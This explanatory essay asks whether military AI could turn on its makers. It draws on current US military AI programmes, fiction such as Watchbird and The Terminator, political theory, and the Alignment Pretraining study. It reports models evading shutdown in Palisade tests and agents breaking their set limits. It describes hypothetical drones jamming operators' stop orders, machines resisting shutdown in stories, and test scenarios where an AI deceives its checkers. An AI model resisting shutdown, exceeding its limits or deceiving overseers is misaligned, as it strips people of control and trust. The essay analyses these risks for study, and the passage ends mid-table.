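# Could AI turn on the people who built it? The idea of a monster made to fight monsters

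## What does it mean for an AI system to turn on its makers?

An AI system turns on its makers when it harms the people who built or command it, or the political order they built it to protect. Armed forces and cyber-defence units are acquiring AI systems to use against dangerous enemies, and some people fear that such a system could endanger its own side. The fear is much older than computers. It appears in the Jewish legend of the golem and, more recently, in Skynet, the defence computer of the *Terminator* films. Political theorists call the human version the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to overthrow it.

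The general argument is that a protector must be able to hurt or stop somebody to deter anyone, and that this ability can usually be used on others besides enemies. For example, a program that defends a computer network needs permission to read traffic and disconnect machines, and the same permissions let it disconnect the network's own users. A protector is therefore also a possible attacker that is already inside the defences.

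People accept the risk because they fear the enemy more. In October 2026, Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber advisor, argued that hostile users may use AI whatever regulators decide, so the Army's defenders must have it too (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). The general argument shows only that an attack from inside is possible, and many armies have never staged a coup. Whether AI systems deserve more worry than armies do depends on how, specifically, a system could come to do harm.

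### Who the maker is

Several parties could be called the makers of an AI system. The developer trains it, and for the most capable systems the developer is usually a private company. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI won contracts of up to $200 million each from the Pentagon, the US defence department, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The armed force then fits the system to a task, connects it to data or weapons, and commands it. The makers could also include the state, which pays for the system and answers for the results, and the citizens the system is meant to protect.

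These parties can want different things from the same machine. In January 2026 the US defence secretary issued a strategy under which the department is to use AI free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. A usage policy is the developer's list of things customers may not do with its product. Suppose a developer forbids some use and a commander orders it. The system acts against the developer's intention if it complies and against the commander's if it declines. Anyone who claims that an AI "turned on its makers" therefore has to specify which maker they mean.

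Harm to people is easy to recognise, but harm to the political order needs more defence as a category because it can happen without anyone being injured. For example, a president could use surveillance software and police drones to keep the legislature from meeting. Nobody would die, and the operators could truthfully report that every system performed as ordered, but citizens would still have lost the political order they funded these systems to protect. A definition that counted only deaths and injuries would miss this case, which is arguably the worst. The wider definition is harder to apply, because people disagree about what damages a political order and what merely enforces its laws. The clearest cases are those in which a system helps disable elections, courts, a free press or other means of removing or restraining the people in power.

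The fear that an AI system will turn on its makers concerns harm that comes through decisions people have handed to a machine, such as what to hit, what to report or which commands to accept. A rifle that bursts in a soldier's hands also injures the side that bought it, but people would not usually say that it turned on its owner, because it had no such decisions to make.

### The basic terms

A *model* is a trained AI program, here usually a large language model, which produces text, computer code or actions. One example is Google's Gemini, which Pentagon staff can access. An *agent* is a model that people have given tools and a goal, and that takes many steps without a person approving each one. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly defines agents by their ability to carry out complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change. The US Army's Cyber Command began developing agents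 in April 2026 for roles such as data engineer, and now uses them to secure, defend and attack networks. The *operator* is the person or unit that directs a system and can stop it. In Cyber Command, the operators are the staff who check the agents' work.

How closely an operator watches an AI system is a separate question, and official statements tend to leave it unclear. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said all its agent work has "a human in the loop". According to MeriTalk, he also said the machine teams check in with the human team daily. A daily check may be sensible, but it is much looser oversight than approving each step.

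A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one under development. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a flying munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches its list. A drone that only steers itself to a place where a person picks the target is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. The distinction is less clear in practice if targets arrive in seconds and the officer approves them in seconds, because the human decision may then be little more than a formality.

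In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. For example, a simulated drone pilot might get points for each enemy aircraft it shoots down. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A navy might fine-tune a general language model on old sonar reports so that it can sort new ones.

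*Misalignment* is an AI system's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. A supply-planning model would be misaligned if it kept reporting full depots because such reports had scored well in training. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misalignment that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. For example, a cyber unit might train a model to write sabotaged code, and the model might then start giving the unit's own officers dangerous advice about medicine or vehicle repair. *Refusal* is declining to carry out an instruction, as when a pilot will not bomb a hospital or a model will not plan the raid.

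### Four routes to the same harm

An AI system could harm its own side in four ways, each involving a different failure that would need a different safeguard.

The first is *error*, where the system misleads its own side or mistakes it for the enemy. For example, a target-recognition program on an armoured vehicle labels a returning friendly drone as hostile, and the crew shoots it down.

In *goal pursuit*, the system works towards the outcome its training rewarded and removes anyone who would stop it. For example, a drone trained with rewards for destroying air-defence sites might jam the radio link its operator is using to call off a strike.

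*Spread from training* means that harmful behaviour learned for one use appears in others. For example, a model that an intelligence service fine-tuned to deceive enemy officers also deceives the analysts who work with it.

In *capture*, an enemy or an insider directs the system. For example, a foreign intelligence service could steal an operator's credentials and order network-defence agents to shut down the headquarters they guard, or a minister could send police drones against a lawful opposition.

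Only some of these require the system to have anything like a will of its own. Error does not. A landmine has no will, but it can still kill the soldiers who laid it. Capture requires even less, because the machine does exactly what somebody tells it to do, and the harm comes from its obedience. Spread from training is harder to classify. It requires training on a narrow task to change some general disposition of the model, but a model can have a disposition without having a plan.

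Goal pursuit comes closest to the Skynet of the films, but it requires less than they suggest. The system only has to keep steering towards an outcome and have some internal representation of the operator as an obstacle to it. It doesn't need hatred, consciousness or a wish to live. There is a little evidence that current models can behave as if they met these conditions. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether OpenAI's models would let themselves be shut down. NDTV reports that o3 evaded shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, Codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one. These are small numbers from a controlled experiment, and we can't tell from them whether a model was protecting its goal or muddling conflicting instructions. In 2026, AI companies reported that some of their agents had broken the limits set for them outside any such staged shutdown test.

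Asking whether an AI has a will of its own is therefore a poor way to sort serious fears from silly ones. Someone who is certain that machines will never want anything has an answer to one route and perhaps part of a second, but still has to deal with error and capture.

The remedies also conflict. Better testing reduces error. Designers want a system that always accepts a stop order, whoever in the chain of command gives it, to protect against goal pursuit. But they also want it to refuse sometimes to protect against capture, because the person giving the order may be a thief or a usurper. A system with both properties must tell legitimate orders from illegitimate ones, which people under pressure also find difficult.

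### Military AI in December 2026

How much this matters in practice depends on what armed forces have handed over to AI. The US military is the best documented case. Officials told GAO that the defence department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, a count that includes very different kinds of use.

The most widespread systems are chatbots for staff. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the department announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. Its technology chief has claimed that users of the portal, GenAI.mil, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) repeats the claim, which rests on the department's own count. Much of the work is clerical. For example, Army recruiters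 can use a chatbot to find out which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* (2026).

A chatbot cannot shoot anyone, but it can mislead its users, and it can be a valuable target for intruders. Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, described a hypothetical system that could use maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to work out which units will be least ready for action over the next 60 days, even though no single document contains that assessment. An intruder who gained access to the chatbot could ask for it. Lee has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but his reasoning is sound.

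Decision-support systems are used closer to the fighting. Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, identifies objects in imagery and video and alerts analysts to unusual activity in near real time. US strategy documents stress that such systems support personnel and that military leaders remain responsible for decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. This rules out autonomous weapons on paper, but a commander could still act on a wrong assessment.

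Target recognition is moving from the analyst's screen onto vehicles and vessels. AiF, a Russian newspaper, lists projects from what appears to be the same GAO report. The Army wants sensors on its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle that detect and track enemy drones in real time. The Navy is putting target recognition on uncrewed vessels, and Special Operations Command is developing a system called CHAOS to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with their command. In that situation, the unit would be unable to reach the outside people best placed to notice a bad recommendation.

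For that report GAO asked ten officials about ten projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some of the answers. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, as a careful team would. It is more troubling that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, since an operator who is not watching will be slow to notice harm by any of the four routes. Ten projects out of 378 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The department's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help such teams, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

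On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. The US has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The same article gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This explains the hurry, although the figure gives little indication of how many of those drones choose their own targets. Each service will also set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

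The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published the timetable of Project Agincourt, the team that is setting it up:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | The project's leaders issue the memo with the deadlines |
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance due to the forces, including on careers in robotics |
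| 31 December 2026 | Talks due with Congress on the command's proposed authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Nomination of the first permanent commander due |
| 1 October 2027 | Target for initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start work in basic form |

A new combatant command must be authorised by law. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has. They describe the mission as building and sustaining affordable unmanned equipment on a large scale. That description leaves open how much of the equipment will select targets without an operator, and who will be able to stop it.

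## What goes wrong in stories about artificial protectors?

In most stories about artificial protectors, the plot depends on who can stop the machine, and when. The enemy is usually real and the protector works for a while, but the failures differ. Sometimes a person forgets a precaution, and sometimes the machine follows its instructions too literally. Only in a few stories does it come to hate its makers, so a reader who remembers only the revolts will look for the wrong warning signs.

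### The golem, Frankenstein's creature and the robots

The golem is a clay figure that a learned rabbi brings to life with sacred letters or a divine name. The best-known version is set in sixteenth-century Prague, where Christians accuse the city's Jews of murdering children for their blood, a false charge that often led to massacres. Rabbi Judah Loew makes a golem to guard the ghetto and catch the people who plant evidence. This protective version is modern, though many people think it is a medieval legend. Stories about Loew's golem printed in the first half of the nineteenth century mostly describe a servant. The protector became popular through a book that Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published in 1909 and passed off as the work of Loew's son-in-law.

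The golem that guards and the golem that runs wild began in different stories. In the story of the golem as servant, Loew removes the divine name from it every Friday so that it rests on the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem goes on a rampage until he removes the name. The shutdown routine fails because it depends on one man's memory. Rosenberg's protector mostly does its job, and Loew returns it to clay once the danger has passed. H. Leivick combined the two in a Yiddish verse play of 1921, in which a golem made to save the Jews sheds their blood, so the supposedly ancient story of a protector that turns on its own people is about as old as the word "robot".

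In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein makes his creature out of ambition, not to fight an enemy, so it doesn't belong among the artificial protectors it is often listed with. His failure is to abandon it as soon as it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak, looks for company and starts killing only after people have repeatedly driven it away. Kinder treatment might have saved Victor's family, but it wouldn't stop a targeting program from misidentifying a friendly drone as hostile.

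Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is much closer to the military fear. A company sells artificial workers as cheap labour. Human workers riot against them, and people arm the robots to put down the riots. Governments then buy robots as soldiers and fight more wars with them. Meanwhile, a scientist at the factory alters the temperament of some robots at the request of a woman who hopes to give them something like a soul. The altered robots lead a revolt that kills every human except one.

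The revolt requires both decisions. Resentful robots might have gone on strike instead if they had no weapons. Armed robots would have kept shooting people on their owners' orders if they had felt no resentment. That second outcome would also be bad, because the robots in the play were killing citizens under orders years before they rebelled. Audiences remember the uprising more than these earlier killings, which are an example of what the previous section called capture.

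### A machine that prevents murder

Sheckley's *Watchbird*, a magazine story from February 1953, gives the clearest account of how a protector could fail without malice. In the story, most people who are about to kill give off unusual brain waves and gland secretions. Seven companies build flying machines, called watchbirds, that detect these signals and knock the attacker down with an electric shock. The machines are meant to stop ordinary murders rather than a foreign enemy.

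But some murderers do not give off the signals, so the simple machine would stop only an estimated 70% of murders. The companies therefore add learning circuits, which let a watchbird work out new signs of murder and share them instantly with all the others. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, objects that a machine should not make such decisions. He had testified that the birds needed the circuits, though, and he gives way when the government's representative reminds him of the innocent people who die every year.

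Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, assures him that the design is foolproof. A watchbird is meant to stop living organisms from committing murder, which its circuits define as "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions of a living organism". It can detect most murderers by their signals, but must identify the rest by reasoning from the definition. Nobody has told it which things count as living organisms, or that some killing is lawful.

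At first the watchbirds do very well. One stuns a panicking robber before he can shoot a grocer. Another kills a hired gunman who gives off no signal because he feels nothing about his work, the kind of case the learning circuits were meant to handle. Violent crime falls by half, and then by half again. When a watchbird then attacks a slaughterhouse worker, Gelsen tells the meat packers to mechanise and goes back to his paperwork.

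The watchbirds then keep widening their definition of murder. One stops an execution, and others stop a farmer whipping his horse and a hunter aiming at a deer. Another drives a surgeon away from the operating table, and his patient dies. When an old man with a weak heart is about to swat a fly, a watchbird gives him a mild shock that kills him.

The government orders a shutdown, but the watchbirds have no central control, and workers can switch one off only when it returns for its weekly repair. After workers disable some of the birds, the others compare data and conclude that watchbirds are also living organisms and that turning one off is therefore murder. They stop returning because their order to return is weaker than their order to preserve life. Sheckley states that the birds have no consciousness, and nothing in the story requires them to want to live.

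Soon the birds protect cars, radios, grain and the earth itself, so farmers can neither plough nor harvest. Because the birds now count many more acts as murder, their data show murder rising. They conclude that ordinary shocks have failed and begin giving lethal ones. Real homicides rise too, because the birds are too busy protecting spiders' prey and parked cars to stop them. Luckily, the police captain has kept a few homicide detectives.

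The manufacturers respond with the Hawk, a faster and better armoured machine that hunts watchbirds. It also learns, and the engineers give it no restricting circuits because they are in a hurry and think remote control would be too slow. Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds run down instead, which should take no more than a year. But people are already starving, and the government's representative tells him that disobedience will be treason. Gelsen asks Macintyre what the Hawks will hunt once the watchbirds are gone. At the end, a Hawk discovers that there are other types of living organism to kill.

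The story separates resistance to shutdown from hostility, which films tend to treat as the same thing. It also makes the engineers' choice difficult, because the birds use the same kind of inference to catch a hired gunman as to catch a hunter. Removing the learning circuits would mean accepting the murders that simpler birds cannot detect. The better criticism is of how the companies deployed the machines. They let the birds learn unmonitored and relied on an off switch that required the birds' cooperation. When that failed, they built a more dangerous machine with fewer limits.

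By the watchbirds' own definition of murder, a watchbird that kills a farmer is one living organism stopping the functions of another, so the other birds should attack it. Sheckley avoids this a little too conveniently, with a provision that lets the birds kill murderers when other means fail. A real program with orders that conflict this badly might stop working.

Current language models also make the literal version less plausible, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing and can explain why fishing is not murder. But a system that knows what people mean by an instruction may still not act on it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used fables about wishes granted too literally to warn that machines might not do what people mean.

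### Machines built for a war

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953), published later the same year, describes a similar failure in wartime. The Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war, and the American government has fled to the Moon. American engineers respond by building the claws, small robots with spinning blades that seek out the warmth of living bodies. The claws turn the war around within about a year.

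Soldiers on the claws' own side wear a metal wrist tab whose radiation disables any claw nearby. The claws can't distinguish friend from enemy, so they attack any soldier who loses his tab. People are too frightened to go near the underground factories, so the factories repair the claws and design new ones on their own. They then produce machines that look like a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear, to get people to let them into bunkers. They also line the new machines with lead, which stops the tabs from working on them.

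The decisive mistake was to hand over the design work without a way to ensure that each new model kept the safeguard. The machines' original purpose never changed. Tasso, who seems to be a young Russian woman but turns out to be one of the machines, tells the American major that they are doing what his side designed them to do.

When one soldier says that the claws give him the creeps, another replies, "If we hadn't invented them, they would have." Dick never tells us whether that is true, but he does show one harm that this argument leaves out. After the Soviets discover the new models, they send a runner to propose talks, and the claws kill him on the way. The message survives only because a soldier goes out to search the body. At the end, the major realises that one variety of machine carries a bomb designed to destroy the other varieties, so the arms race has carried on without people.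 Still, Dick was less interested in weapons policy than in who is human and who only appears to be, which he called his "grand theme", according to the fan site Philip K. Dick Fans.

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is the computer network that controls America's nuclear defences. A soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. In the 1991 sequel, however, Skynet starts learning very quickly, and its frightened operators, who have already given it control of the weapons, try to switch it off. It responds by firing missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Because the shutdown attempt provokes the attack, the sequel illustrates goal pursuit better than the original.

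In *Pacific Rim* (2013), governments build giant machines called Jaegers to fight huge creatures that rise from the sea. The narrator says that to fight monsters, "we created monsters of our own". This is the line that best fits the idea of a monster made to fight monsters, and it recalls Nietzsche's warning to those who fight them. But the Jaegers never turn on anyone. Two people steer each machine from inside, and the danger is that the creatures will defeat the Jaegers.

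In the sequel, *Pacific Rim: Uprising* (2018), a company builds drone Jaegers to replace the crews, and a scientist under the enemy's influence secretly puts tissue from the creatures' brains into them. The drones then attack their own side. The enemy takes control of the drones through an insider at the manufacturer, and inspection fails to catch the tampering before they enter service.

The failure in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) is harder to classify. The American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan strategy, and the fourteenth is intelligent enough to question that task. It loses interest in war, decides that philosophical questions matter more and ends up lecturing to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

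Lem's Golem XIV harms nobody directly, so it does not turn on its makers in the sense used here. But its refusal to obey could be disastrous if an enemy attacked while they were relying on it. It would also refuse to help a general stage a coup, because it disobeys good and bad commanders alike.

### What the stories can prove

A story can show that a mechanism makes sense. In "Watchbird", each step towards resisting shutdown follows from the one before, and calling the scenario science fiction does not show that any of the steps is impossible.

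The number of stories in which artificial protectors fail or rebel doesn't show how likely real ones are to do so, because a plot needs something to go wrong to interest an audience. A story about a watchbird that prevented most murders for forty years and was then retired would be dull.

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. One pair is the hope of using AI to dominate others and the fear that AI will rise up against its owners. This pairing helps explain why the protector and the traitor are so often the same machine, because a machine powerful enough to dominate others is also a believable threat to its owners. But the survey covers what people imagine, so it is little evidence of whether real military systems are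 safe.

Fiction also distorts the kind of failure people expect. Film-makers especially favour malice and open revolt because a villain is easy to show on screen. A decision-support system that slightly exaggerates an enemy's strength for six months is much harder to film, though it might lead a government into a war. Capture is also less common in these stories than it should be, and when a machine rebels, the plot tends to place little blame on the commanders. The older works are better in this respect than their reputation suggests. *R.U.R.* and "Watchbird" pay close attention to the orders, contracts and business interests that put the machines in place.

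These distortions may affect policy through public opinion. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons for *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). They found more opposition among people who had seen more films about frightening armed AI. The films may have changed their minds, or people who already disliked such machines may have sought out the films. People who expect an AI to rebel like Skynet may also be poorly prepared to notice a more ordinary failure, such as a bad target list.

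### *The Terminator* in diplomacy

Officials have also made use of these stories. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of machines that can decide to kill. On 11 March 2026 China's defence ministry used *The Terminator* to criticise the United States.

Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesman, was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* explains that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow its Claude model to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. Jiang objected to letting AI influence war decisions too much and to giving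 algorithms power over life and death. TRT World quotes him as adding, "A dystopia depicted in the American film The Terminator could one day come true."

The Chinese original, which Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* prints alongside the English, is a little more pointed. It ends one long sentence with the film's scenario as a possible result of unrestricted militarisation, without the words "one day" to place it in the future. Jiang also said that China opposes using an advantage in AI to seek absolute military dominance.

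Most of what Jiang criticised would be dangerous even without an AI like Skynet that turns on its makers. Commanders could rely too heavily on a mistaken assessment, or a government could use perfectly obedient software to violate another country's sovereignty. The film makes these risks more vivid, but it also suggests that the machine is to blame, when Jiang's complaint is about the people using it.

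The ministry wanted all relevant weapons kept under human control, but it did not argue against building military AI. In June Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026). In August a defence ministry spokesman said that China would gradually build an "intelligent" military system, as reported in RT's *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026). These statements are compatible if the human control is real. But they also show how easily a government can cite *The Terminator* to warn about a rival's machines while it continues to build its own.

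### Can text about bad AI make a model behave badly?

The stories could also affect AI behavior more directly, because language models learn from enormous quantities of text, including film summaries, novels and arguments about Skynet. If much of that text shows AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown, a model might learn that this is how an AI behaves and do the same when a user addresses it as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

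Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of the idea. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out discussion of AI and unfavourable material on other non-human intelligences, including characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training data.

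Other versions were also trained on documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1% of the training text. In some of these documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation does something harmful. In others, an AI in a similar situation behaves well, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative. The documents imitated many kinds of writing, including research papers, news articles and science fiction.

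The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values while deceiving the people who check it. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect would spread to new situations.

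The table gives the share of misaligned choices. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave safely.

| Training text | Questions covered by the extra documents | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
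| Documents about misbehaving AI added only in the last tenth or so | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The filtering result supports the basic idea, since a model trained on little text about AI chose the misaligned action less often. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Developers who worry about *The Terminator* would therefore probably do better to add examples of good conduct than to filter the film out of the training data.

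The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% only brings it to chance. The score on held-out questions did not rise when the documents were spread throughout training. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, but admit they lack a clear explanation.

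Timing seems to matter a great deal. When the team added the documents about misbehaving AI only near the end of the initial training, the model did worse on the held-out questions too, and it was still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. The reversal therefore doesn't show that such text is harmless.

The experiment also shows little about fiction specifically, because the filter removed technical discussion of AI along with the stories, and either could account for the improvement. In a separate test, the team used fiction with good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. This may be because most of a novel is about other things, or because the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions, which would also make their success less impressive. The team did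 not run a matching test with only stories about murderous robots.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from sabotaging a command. These models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, and the team could not afford to train each version several times to see how much the results varied by chance. The good examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points and did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

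## Why has political thought feared the guard as well as the enemy?

Political writers worried about dangerous protectors long before anyone wrote about robots. Some feared that soldiers would rob or overthrow the people who paid them. Others feared that a ruler would use loyal soldiers against his own subjects. A safeguard against one danger can make the other worse, since a perfectly obedient army will never overthrow a king but will also do whatever a bad king orders.

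### Dogs and wolves

In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates and his friends design an ideal city and assign its defence to a class of guardians. Guardians must be fierce to fight well, so Socrates asks what will stop them from being savage to each other and to the other citizens. He first concludes that a good guardian is impossible, but changes his mind when he thinks of well-bred dogs, which are gentle with people they know and hostile to strangers.

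Socrates later returns to the dogs, arguing that it would be "monstrous and shameful" for shepherds to breed dogs that attack the sheep and behave like wolves (Paul Shorey's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). He mentions indiscipline and hunger as possible causes. A dog that attacks out of hunger isn't hostile to the sheep, and the shepherd who failed to feed it deserves much of the blame.

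Plato's main safeguard is education, which should make the guardians gentle to their own side as well as brave. But when Glaucon says that their education is surely a good one, Socrates says only that they need the right education, whatever that is. He therefore has the city watch future guardians from childhood, expose them to fears and pleasures, and reject those who forget that they must do what is best for the city. The city also tells everyone a useful lie, that all the citizens are brothers born from the same earth.

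The best-known precaution bans the guardians from owning property beyond essentials. They eat together and live in houses that anyone may enter. The other citizens pay them a wage that just covers their needs for the year. The ban is meant to remove the guardians' reasons for robbing the people they protect.

Aristotle objected that Plato's city would split into two hostile camps. Shorey replies in a note that Aristotle assumes Plato's precautions will fail. They might well succeed, but Plato gives the other citizens little protection if they don't, because the guardians have the weapons. The citizens' safety depends on the guardians' character and on the guardians having nothing to gain by turning on them.

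### The artificial man and the lion

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after the English Civil War. He opens by comparing the state to an automaton, a machine that moves by springs and wheels like a watch. People build this "artificial man", which is bigger and stronger than a natural one, to protect themselves, and the sovereign power is its soul. Hobbes thought people would live in constant danger from one another without a power they all feared, so he wanted the sovereign's power to be absolute. He knew a sovereign could abuse it, but he thought even bad government was much better than civil war.

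Locke, in *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), rejected the bargain of submitting to an absolute king for protection from one's neighbours. He argued that people set up governments because, without a common authority, everyone is the judge in his own case. An absolute king remains the judge in his own case, so his subjects have no one to appeal to when he injures them. They are worse off with him than they were with their neighbours, because he commands far more force and they have given up the right to defend themselves. He may provide courts to settle their quarrels, but Locke compared this to an owner keeping his working animals from injuring one another because they are useful to him. Locke thought it foolish to take precautions against polecats and foxes and then "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

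Hobbes and Locke disagree partly about which danger is worse. Enough polecats and foxes may do more damage in total than a lion, and Hobbes had seen what a civil war could do. But Locke also thought people could have a government strong enough to enforce the law and still subject to it. If he was right, a frightening enemy is a reason to have a protector, but not to leave that protector unrestrained.

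Locke's lion also represents a different danger from Plato's wolf. Plato worries about guards who stop serving the city, while Locke worries about an absolute king who is so hard to resist because his soldiers may serve him perfectly. With AI, the danger comparable to Locke's is an insider taking control of it, rather than the machine revolting.

### What Nietzsche's warning means

Friedrich Nietzsche warns of another danger in aphorism 146 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). Harper's *Nietzsche on the Danger of Battling Monsters* (2008) prints the German with a translation, in which anyone who fights monsters must watch out "lest he in the process become a monster himself". Nietzsche adds that if you look into an abyss for long enough, it looks back into you.

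Nietzsche's aphorism is about the danger to the fighter's own character and involves no servant or weapon that might rebel. For example, a government might set up a secret police force to catch terrorists and end up torturing innocent suspects. It would then have become what Nietzsche feared, even if every officer obeyed orders. If a decent government's drone mistakes its own troops for the enemy, the result may be terrible, but the government has not become a monster.

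Nietzsche's aphorism about fighting monsters comes in a chapter of short sayings, and he doesn't argue for it. It works better as advice to watch for signs of becoming like the enemy than as a prediction, since plenty of people have fought brutal enemies and gone back to ordinary lives. The nearest parallel in AI is the finding that training a model on harmful tasks can change how it behaves on other tasks, because this also concerns how the work affects whoever does it.

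### The civil-military problem

Modern political scientists usually start from Peter Feaver's version of the problem. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) asked how a country can have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. He saw this as a special case of the common problem of making sure that people you put in charge of something do what you want, which is harder when those people are armed.

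Samuel Huntington's answer, in 1957, was to make officers more professional. Feaver thought that the sociologist Morris Janowitz had offered essentially the same answer, and doubted that it was enough. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes his view that civilians in a democracy are entitled to command even when the officers know more. In *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) looked back on thirty years of American experience and concluded that he had been right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. He now emphasises norms, especially that civilians "have the right to be wrong".

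That norm would be hard for a machine to follow too. Suppose a planning system predicts battles better than its commander, and the commander tells it to stop an operation it rates as likely to succeed. A system designed only to produce the best military result would have no reason to obey. Its designers would have to make it accept orders it rates as mistakes.

### The general's choice

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a greater outside threat does not make a coup more likely. Feaver's problem seems to imply the opposite, because the ruler has to build a stronger army to meet the threat. McMahon and Slantchev describe the problem as a mathematical game between a ruler and a general.

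The ruler moves first, choosing a general and deciding how many troops and weapons to give him. The army's strength is these resources multiplied by the general's competence. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, which carries a penalty for him even if it succeeds. After that the enemy attacks, and whoever holds power has to face it. A general who has just seized the throne will lose it if he can't defeat the enemy.

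Let *s* be the army's strength, on a scale where the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and let *T* be the strength of the enemy. The coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), and the army beats the enemy with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). The general's position under the present ruler is worth *b*, where ruling the country himself would be worth 1 and death or prison 0. The coup costs him *c*. His two choices are then worth:

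- loyalty: *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*)
- a coup: *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*

He stays loyal if the first is at least as large as the second, which happens when *T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]. For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30, and used a small threat of 1 and a large threat of 4. An army of strength 4 gives the following results.

| | Small threat (*T* = 1) | Large threat (*T* = 4) |
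|---|---|---|
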